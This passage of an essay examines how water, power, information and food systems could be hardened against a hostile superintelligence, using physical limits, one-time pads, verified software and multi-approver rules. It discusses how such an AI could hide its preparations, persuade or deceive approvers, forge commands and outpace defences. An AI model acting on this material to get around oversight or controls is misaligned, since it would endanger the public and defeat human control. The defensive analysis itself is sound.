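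Sotos would reply that a superintelligence still has to build what it invents. This is less reassuring if a very destructive device can be inexpensive. *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) examines at length whether it can. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is roughly that technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world becomes much better at policing and governing itself.

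Nielsen starts from Bostrom's thought experiment about a world in which nuclear weapons are easy to make. The Manhattan Project spent more than $20 billion in 2023 money to build the first ones, and Nielsen points out that nobody could have known in advance that it would take such an effort. The energy a weapon releases would be cheap to buy as electricity, so the energy doesn't explain the expense. Expert opinion was also unreliable. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, declared that the atomic bomb would never go off.

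He then describes an imaginary planet whose atmosphere is carbon dioxide and whose sands are grains of magnesium with a thin protective coating. Ordinary fires go out there, so its inhabitants have never seen one and would find the idea absurd. But magnesium burns hot enough to take oxygen from carbon dioxide. The inhabitants are safe only because nobody understands this chemistry. Anyone who did could use a little oxygen and an intense spark to start a fire that spread across the planet, without needing a factory.

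Nielsen thinks it is reasonable, up to a point, to argue that anything so easy would already have happened on Earth by chance. But even billions of years of chance cover only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of matter. Someone with a deep understanding would go straight to the promising ones, and if a superintelligence has any advantage over people, it should have this one.

None of this shows that cheap and ruinous methods exist. Nielsen calls the question open, and adds that it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that Bostrom's hypothesis is false. The evidence doesn't support a much stronger conclusion. But one unknown method would be enough to avoid Sotos's delay, and people can't estimate the chance that one exists by listing the methods they know.

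Nielsen now thinks that the existence of such "recipes for ruin" depends partly on the state of the world. He once thought it depended only on the laws of physics and the available technology. Whether a new microbe causes a pandemic, for example, depends partly on how well people's immune systems can respond to it. His revised view helps the case for hardening, because people can change the state of the world without knowing which recipe they are spoiling. If his imaginary planet had wide strips of bare rock between its sands, a fire might destroy one region and spare the rest.

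Stored food works the same way, since it feeds people whatever has stopped the deliveries. Gruetzemacher goes further, arguing that defenders don't have to outsmart a superintelligence if their systems rely on physical and mathematical constraints that it can't get around. But his examples assume that systems that are secure today would also resist a superintelligence. A constraint also protects only what it covers, so an unbreakable lock on a reservoir's control room wouldn't stop an attack that doesn't involve the control room.

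### Which objections shorten the window and which remove it

Self-copying agents, poorly protected equipment and human helpers can all greatly reduce the acquisition time, perhaps from years to weeks. But the superintelligence still has to produce a first specimen, break into a system or recruit somebody, and hardening can make each of those steps take longer. Karnofsky's army of human-level AIs is a similar case as long as it still needs somewhere safe to run.

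If a superintelligence successfully hides its preparations, acquiring the means to attack takes as long as before, but defenders have no window to respond because they detect it only after it has finished. They also have no window if people have already given it control of the infrastructure, since it then has the means before it takes any hostile step. Slowing acquisition helps in neither case. The remaining protections must work without warning, as a pressure limit does, or make it bearable to switch the machine off late. An invention might also shorten the window, if it needs unusual materials or long testing, or remove it, if anyone with the right idea could build it from ordinary things.

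A superintelligence can combine these methods, for instance by paying people who don't know what they are working on to run factories that are already automated. Measures that only gain time therefore lose value as machines do more of the physical work.

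## Energy and water: limits built into the equipment

A protection that must work without advance warning has to be built into the equipment. For a waterworks, Sotos's rule of assuming the worst about the central system means asking what a hostile superintelligence could do with the operator's password, then changing the pumps and tanks until the damage would be tolerable.

### The nuclear precedent

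Sotos offers the controls on US nuclear weapons as a precedent but doesn't describe them. Two well-known controls are meant to keep a rogue officer from using a weapon alone. A coded lock, called a permissive action link, keeps a weapon from arming until someone enters a code that higher authorities hold. A two-person rule forbids anyone to be alone with a weapon and requires at least two people to act together to launch a missile.

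These controls make the weapons less ready for use. If an attack destroyed the headquarters that held the codes, a loyal crew might be unable to retaliate. Weapon designers call this the "always/never" problem, because the weapon must always work when the proper authority orders it and never work otherwise. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said the US Air Force once set the codes on its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so the codes would not delay a launch. The Air Force denied this. Britain has left its missile submarines able to fire without a code from shore.

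The precedent only partly fits Sotos's rule. A coded lock restricts who can give an order, but a weapon that receives the right code explodes with full force. If a superintelligence obtained the codes, or deceived the people who hold them, the lock would not reduce the damage. If we assume the worst of the controller, we need a limit that applies even to properly authorised commands. Such a limit is hardly possible for a nuclear missile, whose purpose is destruction, but a waterworks can do its job without being able to poison anyone.

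### From the worst outcome to a physical limit

The US Department of Energy's Idaho National Laboratory (INL) has developed a method for finding such limits, called consequence-driven cyber-informed engineering. According to Oberhaus's *Consequence-driven Cyber-informed engineering* (2025), INL's researchers spent years finding and closing weaknesses in energy infrastructure before concluding that nobody could patch them all. The method therefore assumes that a skilled and determined attacker will get into the network.

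A company begins by naming the worst things that could happen to the services it must provide. It then maps the equipment, suppliers and other systems that each service depends on. Next, its engineers work out, as an attacker would, where an attack would have to take place and what the attacker would need to know. Finally, they look for a way to block a step the attack depends on.

Miller and Freeman (2020), in *CCE Phase 4*, give the example of an industrial storage tank filled by a computer-controlled pump. Suppose the worst outcome is an overflow, which can happen only if the pump keeps running after the tank is full. The engineers install a separate float switch that physically cuts the pump's power when the liquid gets too high. An attacker can still make the computer report an empty tank and order the pump to run, but the pump will stay off.

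Miller and Freeman call a measure like the float switch a *protection*, because a computer attack alone cannot cause the outcome it guards against. They use *mitigation* for measures that help people detect, respond to or recover from an attack, or that make an attack take more resources. A mitigation is useful against a superintelligence only if it gains enough time, whereas the float switch works however late anyone notices the attack.

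INL also teaches a broader approach, cyber-informed engineering, which applies the same thinking from the earliest stages of design. The exercise in Wright and Lampe's *Cyber-Informed Engineering Workbook* (2024) is about a fictional small water utility that wants to run its pumping stations through internet-based software. The utility would like safeguards that depend on physics, have no network connection, and are visible so that staff can check them without a computer.

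A superintelligence might falsify every screen in the control room, so it would be very important that engineers could check safeguards by hand. For example, an engineer can lift a float and see whether the pump stops. Protection also depends on how a safeguard is wired. Training slides from APWA, a public works association, suggest putting a pressure switch downstream of each pump and wiring it to the pump's controller. If an attacker could reprogram the controller to ignore the switch, this setup would offer less protection than a switch that cut the power directly.

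Starting from the worst outcome can also save money. INL worked with a large natural gas company to find out how an attacker might cut off enough gas to affect electricity generation. They started with thousands of miles of pipeline and narrowed the danger to a handful of compressor stations and digital devices. INL first tried the method with the utility Florida Power and Light. Oberhaus calls that trial a success, but he was writing for INL and gives no figures for how much it reduced the potential damage. The programme has received more than $40 million in federal funding since 2018.

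### A dose that no command can exceed

Waterworks add chemicals to disinfect water or adjust its acidity, and some add fluoride to protect teeth. For a steady flow, the calculation is:

dose (mg/L) = pump rate (litres a day) × chemical concentration (g/L) ÷ water flow (cubic metres a day)

Suppose a water treatment plant processes 10,000 cubic metres a day and needs a dose of 2 mg/L of a chemical, supplied as a solution containing 500 grams per litre. The pump has to deliver 40 litres of solution a day. If it physically cannot deliver more than 100 litres a day, it can add at most 50,000 grams of the chemical, a dose of 5 mg/L. A pump with ten times that capacity could raise the dose to 50 mg/L.

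Software could limit either pump to 40 litres, and on a normal day the operators would see no difference. But anyone who took over the software could remove the limit. Whether 5 mg/L is safe depends on the chemical, so the engineers have to choose the pump based on the particular danger.

CISA, the US government's cyber-security agency, recommends physical limits of this kind in *Compromise of U.S. Water Treatment Facility* (2021). It lists the sizes of the chemical pump and reservoir and the gearing on valves among the features that can physically prevent dangerous conditions. CISA was responding to a report that an intruder had raised the level of lye at a Florida treatment plant, where staff noticed and corrected the change at once. The FBI later told CyberScoop that it could not confirm that a targeted intrusion started the incident. The advice is sound either way, because a pump too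 small to cause harm also protects people from an employee's mistake.

A small pump limits the dose only while enough water is flowing. If demand fell to a quarter of its usual level at night, the 100-litre pump running at full speed would produce a dose of 20 mg/L. If the water stopped, the chemical would collect in the pipe. The Arkansas Department of Health requires that fluoride equipment be unable to run unless the waterworks is pumping water. This safeguard can withstand a hostile controller only if it doesn't depend on a flow reading that software can fake.

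Another protection is a *day tank*, a small tank that feeds the pump and holds one day's supply of the chemical, which would be 40 litres in this example. The pump's size already limits how strong the dose can be, and the day tank also limits how much chemical can enter the water before somebody refills it. The table assumes that the water flows steadily and that an attacker runs the pump at full speed.

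| Pump's maximum | Supply | Highest dose | Time at that dose | Chemical added in a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 litres a day | Large storage tank | 5 mg/L | All day | 50 kg |
| 100 litres a day | 40-litre day tank | 5 mg/L | 9.6 hours | 20 kg |
| 1,000 litres a day | Large storage tank | 50 mg/L | All day | 500 kg |
| 1,000 litres a day | 40-litre day tank | 50 mg/L | 58 minutes | 20 kg |

The American Dental Association's *Fluoridation Facts* (2025) calls a day tank the most reliable protection against adding too much fluoride. It would be much less reliable if an attacker could trigger a refill. For one fluoride chemical, Arkansas therefore tells waterworks with large storage tanks to fill the day tank with a manually controlled pump. A Utah rule (reproduced by Justia) requires a day tank at fluoridation sites without on-site operators, unless they have two other secondary safeguards.

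Such equipment is worth having even if nobody ever attacks. In May 1992, too much fluoride entered the water in Hooper Bay, an Alaskan village. An estimated 296 people fell ill and one died, according to the Indian Health Service.

None of this stops an attacker from adding too little of the chemical. If the chemical were a disinfectant, the large pump with the day tank would overdose the water for an hour and leave it untreated for the next 23. The works would also need a way to test the water independently and add disinfectant by hand.

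### Keeping a power failure short

Electricity is harder to protect because switching equipment off may be what the attacker wants. A *protective relay* disconnects a power line or machine when a measurement such as current or voltage leaves its safe range. It can't prevent a blackout and may cause one, but it can save equipment that would take much longer to replace than to reconnect.

Large transformers, which change the voltage of electricity so that it can travel long distances, are the most worrying example. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that they can take years to replace, and Wood Mackenzie, an energy consultancy, put delivery times at 80 to 210 weeks in 2024. Manufacturers build many of them for a particular site, so a spare may not fit elsewhere. If an attack destroyed five of a utility's large transformers and it had two suitable spares, it would have to wait between a year and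 a half and four years for the other three, or borrow them from another utility.

A relay also has to be out of the attacker's reach. In a 2007 test, INL engineers wrecked a large diesel generator using only computer commands. Older relays are mechanical and have no network connection, but many modern ones accept new settings remotely. A utility can let its control room read a relay's measurements while requiring someone at the substation to change its settings.

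Protecting each device separately may not be enough. Hendrycks and colleagues describe an attack on household thermostats that causes power surges large enough to burn out transformers. Each thermostat could stay within its permitted temperature range while thousands of them together overloaded the grid. The transformer therefore needs its own protection that disconnects it in time, even when every device it serves appears to be working normally.

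The best-known attack on a power grid shows the value of being able to operate one by hand. On 23 December 2015, hackers who had been inside the computer networks of three Ukrainian electricity distributors for months remotely opened switches at substations, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. Staff drove to the substations and closed the switches by hand, restoring power to most customers within about six hours. The hackers had also disabled some of the equipment for controlling substations remotely, so the companies had to keep running parts of their grids manually long afterwards.

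According to Miller and Freeman, none of the companies that lost power had detected the hackers beforehand. Another Ukrainian power company had found an intruder months earlier. It failed to shut the intruder out completely, but Miller and Freeman think it may have disrupted the intruder enough to be spared from the attack.

Water utilities have recovered in much the same way. *Securing water systems against cyber-threats* (Menser, 2025) describes a November 2023 attack by an Iran-based group that shut down a system in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. The utility resumed work manually and kept supplying its customers. CISA's *Ongoing Cyber Threats to U.S. Water and Wastewater Systems* (2021) reports that after criminals attacked a wastewater plant in Maine in 2021, operators controlled it on site and made more frequent rounds until they restored its computer.

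Menser points out that many American water systems can easily return to manual operation because they are decades old and use analogue equipment. Utilities will lose this advantage as they modernise unless they deliberately preserve it. Staff also need gauges they can trust, because a valve that turns by hand isn't much help if the only pressure reading comes through a network the attacker controls.

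A grid can also limit a failure by splitting into smaller parts. A hospital, a pumping station and the surrounding streets might have enough generators, batteries or solar panels to disconnect from the main grid and run on their own. They would need fuel and practice, along with controls that don't depend on the system that has failed. (Such a local grid could also keep a hostile AI's computers running, which complicates an emergency shutdown.)

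### Recent attacks and how exposed utilities are

Cyberattacks in 2025 reached physical equipment in several countries, though the ones that officials have described did limited damage. In April, hackers opened a valve at a dam in Bremanger, Norway, and released about 500 litres of water a second for four hours. The head of Norway's police security service later blamed pro-Russian hackers. Nobody was hurt, because the river below could carry far more water than the valve released. The hackers controlled the valve, but they couldn't release water faster than its size allowed.

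In October 2025, Canada's national cyber-security centre reported that activists had changed the pressure settings at a water facility and worsened service for the local community. According to a January 2026 account by CERT Polska, Poland's cyber-response team, attackers struck more than 30 Polish wind and solar farms on 29 December 2025, along with a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. The farms lost contact with the grid operator but kept generating electricity, and the plant kept supplying heat.

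These attacks support Sotos's claim that humans can already misuse such systems, but they are weak evidence about a superintelligence. Some attackers want attention or don't fully understand the equipment they have reached. A superintelligence could study its target much more thoroughly and wait until a failure would do the most harm.

American water utilities have many weaknesses that either kind of attacker could exploit. In November 2024, the inspector general of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reported that a scan of 1,062 drinking-water systems serving 193 million people had found critical or high-risk weaknesses in 97 of them, which serve about 27 million. In May 2024, the EPA said that more than 70 per cent of the systems it had inspected since September 2023 were violating basic legal requirements to assess risks and plan for emergencies.

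Some of the weaknesses will remain for years. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that utilities often can't update software promptly because their systems have to run without interruption, its developer has gone out of business, or other equipment works only with the old version. But the number of weaknesses doesn't show how much harm an intruder could do. A plant with an outdated computer and a correctly sized pump may be safer than one with excellent passwords and a pump ten times too large. The inspector general's scan can't tell these plants apart, so officials would also need to inspect the equipment.

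### The price of a physical limit

A smaller pump may cost no more than a large one in a new waterworks, but replacing the pumps in existing stations is expensive. The utility in Wright and Lampe's exercise has a tight budget and would have to install any safeguard at every station. Idaho has hundreds of community water systems, most serving 3,300 people or fewer. The state now favours water grant applications that include cyber-informed engineering, and Menser reports that 45 per cent of the utilities that responded to the state's letters in 2024 planned to include it. He also cites a consultant's view that about 80 per cent of the changes utilities need are relatively straightforward, though the consultant's firm licenses one of INL's methods and so has some interest in saying this.

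Utilities also lose some of the convenience of remote control. In Wright and Lampe's exercise, staff have to travel one to two hours to reach the more distant stations, which is why the utility wants internet-based software. The utility could keep remote monitoring and send staff only to change the most important settings, but it would then respond more slowly to a burst pipe.

A limit can also hamper the response to an emergency. If a flood contaminated the source, the works might need more disinfectant than its small pump could deliver. The works could keep a larger pump disconnected in a locked room, but someone would have to fetch it. This is a milder form of the always/never problem. Limiting devices can also fail. A float switch, for example, can stick and leave a tank empty. Miller and Freeman warn that any change can introduce new risks and recommend a review before the company makes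 it.

Someone on site can bypass almost any of these protections. In 1988, a relief driver delivering aluminium sulphate to an unattended water treatment works in Cornwall, England, put 20 tonnes of it into the wrong tank by mistake. This contaminated the water supply of about 20,000 people. A superintelligence might trick a driver into doing the same by changing a delivery note. A differently shaped connector on each tank could prevent that mistake, but not deliberate sabotage by someone with tools.

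Requiring a person on site to disable equipment greatly slows a superintelligence. It can send the same command to a hundred networked pumping stations at once, but to disable a hundred float switches it has to get someone to visit each one. Utilities that used networked robots for maintenance would lose much of this protection.

The method also depends on engineers thinking of the right dangers. Wright and Lampe ask each participant to list up to five serious outcomes, but a superintelligence could look for one that nobody listed. Miller and Freeman recommend bringing in specialists who haven't worked on the earlier steps, because they may notice what the original team missed.

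Engineers can also choose limits that protect against more than one plan of attack. Keeping less of a dangerous chemical on site reduces the harm from a leak, a fire or an overdose, even if it happens in a way nobody foresaw. It can't stop someone from using a forged warning to scare a town away from safe drinking water.

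## Information systems: code, secrets and people

A forged warning about drinking water does harm only if people believe it. Defenders can't limit that harm by limiting the length of messages, the way a small pump limits a dose, because ten words can do as much damage as ten thousand. They can instead try to keep some information secret from a hostile superintelligence and make the rest very hard to forge. That can work only if Sotos's second premise is true, that a superintelligence does not necessarily see everything.

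### What a superintelligence might not find out

Sotos's premise is almost certainly true as worded, but a defender needs particular facts to stay hidden from a machine that is looking for them. A superintelligence will probably guess a plant manager's password if it is her dog's name, and can probably read her emergency plan if she has discussed it by email.

Some things are hard to predict even for a machine that reasons perfectly. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, a small error in the starting measurements keeps doubling. A forecast stays useful for:

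useful time = doubling time × log₂(largest tolerable error ÷ starting error)

If errors double every two days, a machine that measures the weather a thousand times more precisely than we do can forecast only about 20 days further ahead. *Superintelligence is not omniscience* argues that, like the weather, single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically in some circumstances but not others. It is much less clear that this makes a whole person's decisions unpredictable, and a superintelligence may not need to predict them, just as a fraudster who sends a thousand emails doesn't need to know who will answer.

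Secrecy about plans can be a large advantage. *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI* illustrates this with a version of chess in which only one player can see all the pieces. It suggests that the people directing a defence talk over secure channels, so that the AI also has to guess. For example, if an electricity company has repair crews waiting at ten of its hundred substations, an attacker who doesn't know which ten can't simply avoid them. A RAND report on protecting AI companies' technical insights warns that secrets people carry in their heads can still leak through a conversation or a visible screen, but adds that companies can take practical steps to reduce the risk.

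### Defences that rest on mathematics and physics

Vermeer and Heitzenrater (2025), in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?*, propose basing defences on limits that no intelligence could overcome. They build on earlier RAND work by Geist and Moon. Some of these limits are computational, because certain problems take more steps than any computer could perform. Others come from physics or from information theory, the mathematics of how much a message can reveal. They offer this as a hypothesis for others to test and don't claim that perfect defence is possible.

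They describe defences in terms that security engineers already use. A *primitive* is a basic building block that rests on mathematics or physics, such as a truly random number. A *protocol* is a set of rules for combining primitives, such as a rule that two people use each random number only once. *Practices*, such as deciding who carries the numbers from one office to another, keep the protocol workable. A *threat model* is an exact description of what the attacker can do. For example, a letter in a locked drawer is secure if the threat model is a curious visitor without tools, but not if the visitor has a crowbar.

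In one example, Alice wants to send Bob a message that an AI called AIvan is trying to intercept. At first, AIvan can find keys stored on a computer, and by the end it can invent new physics. Alice and Bob respond by moving their keys offline and adding Faraday shielding, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. They then adopt post-quantum algorithms, ciphers meant to resist quantum computers. Their last resort is a one-time pad.

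They need the last resort because nobody has proved that the ciphers in common use are unbreakable. Guessing the key would take too long to be a threat, since a 256-bit key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that, setting aside human constraints, better software could multiply effective computing power by about 10¹² and better chips by about 10⁶. Even on the generous assumptions that an attacker can already test 10²¹ keys a second and that both improvements apply fully to guessing keys, testing half of the keys would take about 2 × 10³⁰ years.

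A superintelligence trying to break a cipher would look for a shortcut. *10 quick takes about AGI* points out that computational complexity theory mostly concerns methods that must solve every case of a problem, so it puts few practical limits on what an AI can do. For example, delivery companies find good routes every day, although nobody knows a fast method that always finds the best one. Similarly, a cipher could be hard to break in general but easy to break as people actually use it.

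### Why the one-time pad holds

Suppose Alice wants to tell Bob whether to leave a valve open or shut, and they share a secret pad of random letters. She numbers the alphabet from A = 0 to Z = 25 and adds each letter of her message to the next letter on the pad, subtracting 26 if the total is 26 or more. If her message is OPEN and the next letters on the pad are JBVO, she sends XQZB. Bob subtracts the same letters and gets OPEN.

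AIvan intercepts XQZB. If the pad reads JBVO, the message is OPEN. But if the pad reads FJFI, the message is SHUT. Each of the 456,976 possible four-letter messages matches exactly one pad, and every pad is equally likely. Therefore:

P(message, given the intercepted letters) = P(message)

If the chance that the message was OPEN was 70 per cent before AIvan saw the letters, it is still 70 per cent afterwards. The mathematician Claude Shannon published a proof of this in 1949, and he assumed nothing about the attacker's intelligence or computing power. A superintelligence could list every possible message in an instant, but it couldn't tell from the list which one Alice sent. This is about as strong as evidence for Sotos's premise can be, although it covers only one kind of fact.

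Despite the pad, AIvan can see when Alice sends a message and how long it is, and can alter the message. If it correctly guesses that XQZB means OPEN, it can replace those letters with BIPH, which Bob will read as SHUT. The forgery takes only simple arithmetic and no knowledge of the pad. When the message controls a valve, forgery would be much worse than eavesdropping. Alice can guard against it by adding a short authentication code, computed from the message and an unused part of the pad. Mathematicians have shown how to reduce the chance of a successful forgery to one in a billion or less, again without assuming anything about the attacker's intelligence.

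The pad must also be truly random and as long as everything Alice and Bob send, and they must never reuse any of it. In the 1940s, Soviet agencies used some pages twice, which let American codebreakers read part of their traffic. Somebody has to carry the pad from Alice to Bob, which is impractical for most of the internet but feasible for a control room and its pumping stations. A one-terabyte drive holds enough random data to protect a 100-character command every second for more than 300 years.

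### Software with fewer places to attack

A perfect cipher won't help if AIvan controls Bob's computer, because AIvan can read the message once Bob decodes it. Alice and Bob therefore also need software that AIvan can't take over.

Much of the world's basic software is written in C and C++, languages that allow a program to use memory it hasn't set aside. If a program reserves space for 100 characters and receives 140, the last 40 may overwrite other data, possibly including data that determines what the program does next. An attacker can exploit this to take control. In a *memory-safe* language such as Rust, the program would reject the extra characters or stop.

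Memory errors made up 76 per cent of the security flaws in Google's Android software in 2019. The share had fallen below 20 per cent by 2025, after Google's programmers switched much of their new work to memory-safe languages. Google said in November 2025 that it had found one potential memory flaw in about five million lines of Rust, compared with roughly a thousand per million lines of its older C and C++ code. People have had more years to find flaws in the older code, so the comparison may overstate Rust's advantage, but probably not by a factor of a thousand.

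Memory safety doesn't prevent other mistakes. A payroll program written in Rust can show every employee's salary to any user if its author forgot to check who was asking. Programmers can also switch off some of Rust's checks where they need direct control of the hardware, and an error there can be as serious as one in C.

Mathematical verification can rule out many more mistakes. Engineers write an exact specification of what a program should do, then prove that the program always does it. Testing can't give the same assurance. A program that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and testing a billion of them a second would take 585 years. A proof covers every input, and another program checks each step, so engineers don't have to rely on their own judgment that the proof is correct.

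In 2009, Australian researchers completed such a proof for seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines of code. A kernel controls which programs can use which memory and devices. The work took about 20 person-years, which explains why people have verified small, important components but not whole office networks.

Boeing and DARPA, the US defence research agency, tested the seL4 kernel in an autonomous helicopter over Arizona in February 2017. During the flight, rogue camera software and a virus on a USB stick attacked the helicopter's mission computer. The attacks compromised some of its subsystems but couldn't affect safe flight, because the kernel isolated those subsystems from the critical ones. This was a single flight against human attackers, but it is more relevant to a superintelligence than a test of passwords would be, because the defence didn't depend on keeping intruders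 out.

The proof depends on assumptions, and a superintelligence would look for one that is false. For example, the engineers assume that the processor does what its manual describes. In January 2018, researchers disclosed two flaws, Spectre and Meltdown, that made many processors leak secret data through tiny differences in timing, even when the program could be correct in every line. The specification may also omit something important. Engineers might prove that a controller opens a gate only when it receives the right code, but the controller will still open the gate for anyone who has stolen the code.

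Most existing software will remain unverified for years, so defenders also have to find and repair its flaws. Giving them early access to capable AI models lets them start before attackers have the same tools. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 security flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them as high severity and fixed most of the 22 in its next major release. In the August 2025 final of a DARPA competition, AI systems found 54 of 70 flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and supplied repairs for 11. Other flaws may remain after such repairs, and attackers can search the same code, so the benefit depends partly on whether defenders work faster than attackers.

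### People who can say yes

Even with a secure channel and verified software, a superintelligence could still ask somebody to help it. Eliezer Yudkowsky tried a version of this in his "AI-box" experiments in the 2000s. He played a confined AI that could only exchange text with a person who had the power to release it. He persuaded three of his five opponents, but he kept the conversations private, so nobody can study how he did it. Each opponent also decided alone, with no colleague who had to agree.

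Vermeer and Heitzenrater call people a *side channel*, meaning a way around a security measure. Persuasion can fail and expose the machine attempting it, so they suggest requiring several people to authorise an action.

Suppose four people must all approve before a chemical works can disable its safety system, and a superintelligence has a 30 per cent chance of persuading each one, independently of the others. A single attempt succeeds with probability 0.3⁴, or about 0.8 per cent. But if the superintelligence can try 500 times without consequences, its chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − (1 − 0.0081)⁵⁰⁰, or about 98 per cent.

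Now suppose someone reports one failed attempt in ten, and a report ends the campaign. If s is the chance that one attempt succeeds and r is the chance that someone reports a failure, then:

overall chance of success = s ÷ (s + r × (1 − s))

This comes to about 7.5 per cent. Reporting helps more here than adding approvers. With six approvers and no reporting, the machine would still have a 31 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 500 attempts.

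| Chance of winning over each of four approvers | One attempt | 500 attempts, no reporting | One failure in ten reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01% | 5% | 0.1% |
| 30% | 0.8% | 98% | 7.5% |
| 60% | 13% | Almost 100% | 60% |
| 90% | 66% | Almost 100% | 95% |

The bottom rows matter because nobody knows how persuasive a superintelligence would be. If it could persuade nine people in ten, requiring four approvers would do little to stop it. A more persuasive machine might also make people who refuse a request less likely to report it, perhaps by convincing them that it was an honest mistake.

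The calculation also assumes that the approvers decide independently. Suppose that one attempt in ten uses a trick that deceives all of them, such as a perfect forgery of the director's voice. In the other nine, each approver yields 22 per cent of the time, which keeps the average for each at 30 per cent. The chance that one attempt succeeds then rises from 0.8 per cent to about 10 per cent, and the overall chance with reporting rises from 7.5 per cent to 53 per cent. Adding more approvers would barely help unless they relied on different sources of information.

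An approval recorded in software is only as secure as the software. Vermeer and Heitzenrater also mention *shared-secret schemes*, which avoid this weakness by splitting a key among several people. In the simplest version, the key is the point where a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each of two people knows one other point on the line. Together they can draw the line and read off the key. A single point is compatible with every possible key, so a superintelligence that obtained only one would learn nothing about the key.

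Such schemes can also allow for illness and holidays, such as by letting any four of six keyholders act. This makes them easier for the machine to defeat, since it can fail with two keyholders and still succeed. If it has a 30 per cent chance with each keyholder, its chance of success on one attempt rises from 0.8 per cent, when there are four keyholders and all must act, to 7 per cent.

### How persuasive AI already is

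The 30 per cent in this example is invented, but researchers have measured how persuasive current AI systems are in other settings. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a human or an AI that argued for it, then rated their agreement again. They weren't told whether they were talking to a human or an AI.

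The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics and spent about eight hours preparing. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral subject, and the AI systems moved it by 4.6 points more than the debaters. None of the 275 people tested in the first two experiments had an estimated effect larger than the AI average. In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence.

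The AI systems seem to have won largely by writing more, and faster. They wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the systems to roughly human length and speed, they did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants could barely tell when their partner was making more things up.

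A simple precaution would be for control rooms to accept requests for dangerous actions only on a short form, and to wait before approving them. That would remove the advantage that Hackenburg and colleagues measured, but a superintelligence might have others, and it could use the wait to plan its next message. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that physics allows minds that think tens of thousands of times faster than ours. At 10,000 times human speed, a one-day wait would be equivalent to 27 years of thinking.

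The results don't show how often a trained approver would give in. The participants were survey volunteers with little to lose, whereas an approver has rules to follow and perhaps a job to protect. But the AI systems in the experiments couldn't offer bribes, make threats or pose as the approver's manager. The AI's effect on opinion also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 in a follow-up survey a median of ten months later, though that would help little if the approver had already acted.

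### How much the limits can protect

Several of these safeguards have already failed against people, which is a poor sign for how they would fare against a superintelligence. Stuxnet, malicious software that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, crossed an *air gap*, meaning it reached computers with no connection to the internet. Faraday shielding blocks radio signals, but it doesn't stop an employee from carrying a memory stick out of the building.

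Vermeer and Heitzenrater answer that security engineers have always worked with imperfect defences. They hope only that safeguards based on physical and mathematical limits might "deny, delay, and expose" what a superintelligence does, giving people time to respond. The historical failures are partly consistent with this. The Soviet one-time pads failed because somebody reused them, which doesn't contradict Shannon's proof that such pads are secure when used correctly. Stuxnet took a long time to prepare, and researchers eventually discovered it, but only after it had damaged the centrifuges. A superintelligence could also exploit careless practices, as the American codebreakers did.

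Security engineers also have to re-evaluate a system whenever the system or the threat changes, and a thorough evaluation can take years. If a machine's abilities grew greatly within weeks, it would be attacking defences designed for a weaker opponent. Safeguards that don't depend on the attacker's ability would be least affected. Alice and Bob wouldn't need a new pad design for a cleverer AIvan, but they would have to re-examine the room where they kept the pad.

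New science could make that room unsafe. Engineers can shield it only against the signals they know about, and someone defending a secret in 1850 wouldn't have thought of radio. Vermeer and Heitzenrater include new physics in their threat model, but the one-time pad protects against only part of that threat. No discovery in physics could overturn Shannon's proof, because it is mathematics, but the pad also has to stay secret, and a discovery might let AIvan read it through the wall.

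The largest difficulty may be the number of systems that need protection. An electricity company could require four people to approve one dangerous command, but not every switch it operates. It would have to choose the few commands that could do the most damage and accept weaker protection for the rest. Governments and companies would have to make similar choices for weapons, reactors, cars and everything else a machine could misuse, and many of them don't yet believe there is a superintelligence to prepare for.

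Even an operator who discovers a superintelligence in the network may not be able to tell which computers it controls, so the only safe choice may be to switch off every computer on the network.

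## Food supply and living through an emergency shutdown

If a country switched off every computer to stop a superintelligence, it would also switch off those used to send lorries to shops that have run out of bread. Physical limits like those for waterworks would help a factory that adds preservatives, but an attacker, or the people trying to stop one, could do far more damage by halting deliveries. Protecting food therefore depends mostly on resilience, which means having a way to feed people without power, fuel, fertiliser or networks.

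### From a wheat field to a loaf

Bread depends on energy at every stage, but some failures reach customers much sooner than others. The times below are rough.

| Stage | What it needs | When a failure reaches customers |
|---|---|---|
| Growing wheat | Fertiliser, pesticides, diesel, sometimes powered irrigation | After the next harvest |
| Harvesting and storing grain | Diesel, often electricity or gas for drying | Within months |
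| Milling | Electricity | Within days or weeks |
| Baking | Electricity or gas, clean water | Within a day or two |
| Delivery | Diesel, drivers, ordering software | Within days |
| Selling | Electricity, card payments | At once |

A week without power would close bakeries while the grain sat untouched in silos. A year without power would also shrink the harvest.

*The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023) estimates how far crop yields would fall after a worldwide loss of electricity, using a statistical model fitted to maps of yields, fertiliser, pesticides, irrigation and machinery. In the first year, farmers would still have enough diesel for their tractors but only about an eighth of the usual nitrogen fertiliser, and wheat yields would fall by 37 per cent. Once all the stocks had run out, wheat and maize yields would be 48 per cent below normal,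 soya 42 per cent and rice 35 per cent. Parts of Central Europe could lose 75 per cent, while most African countries would lose much less because their farmers use fewer industrial inputs.

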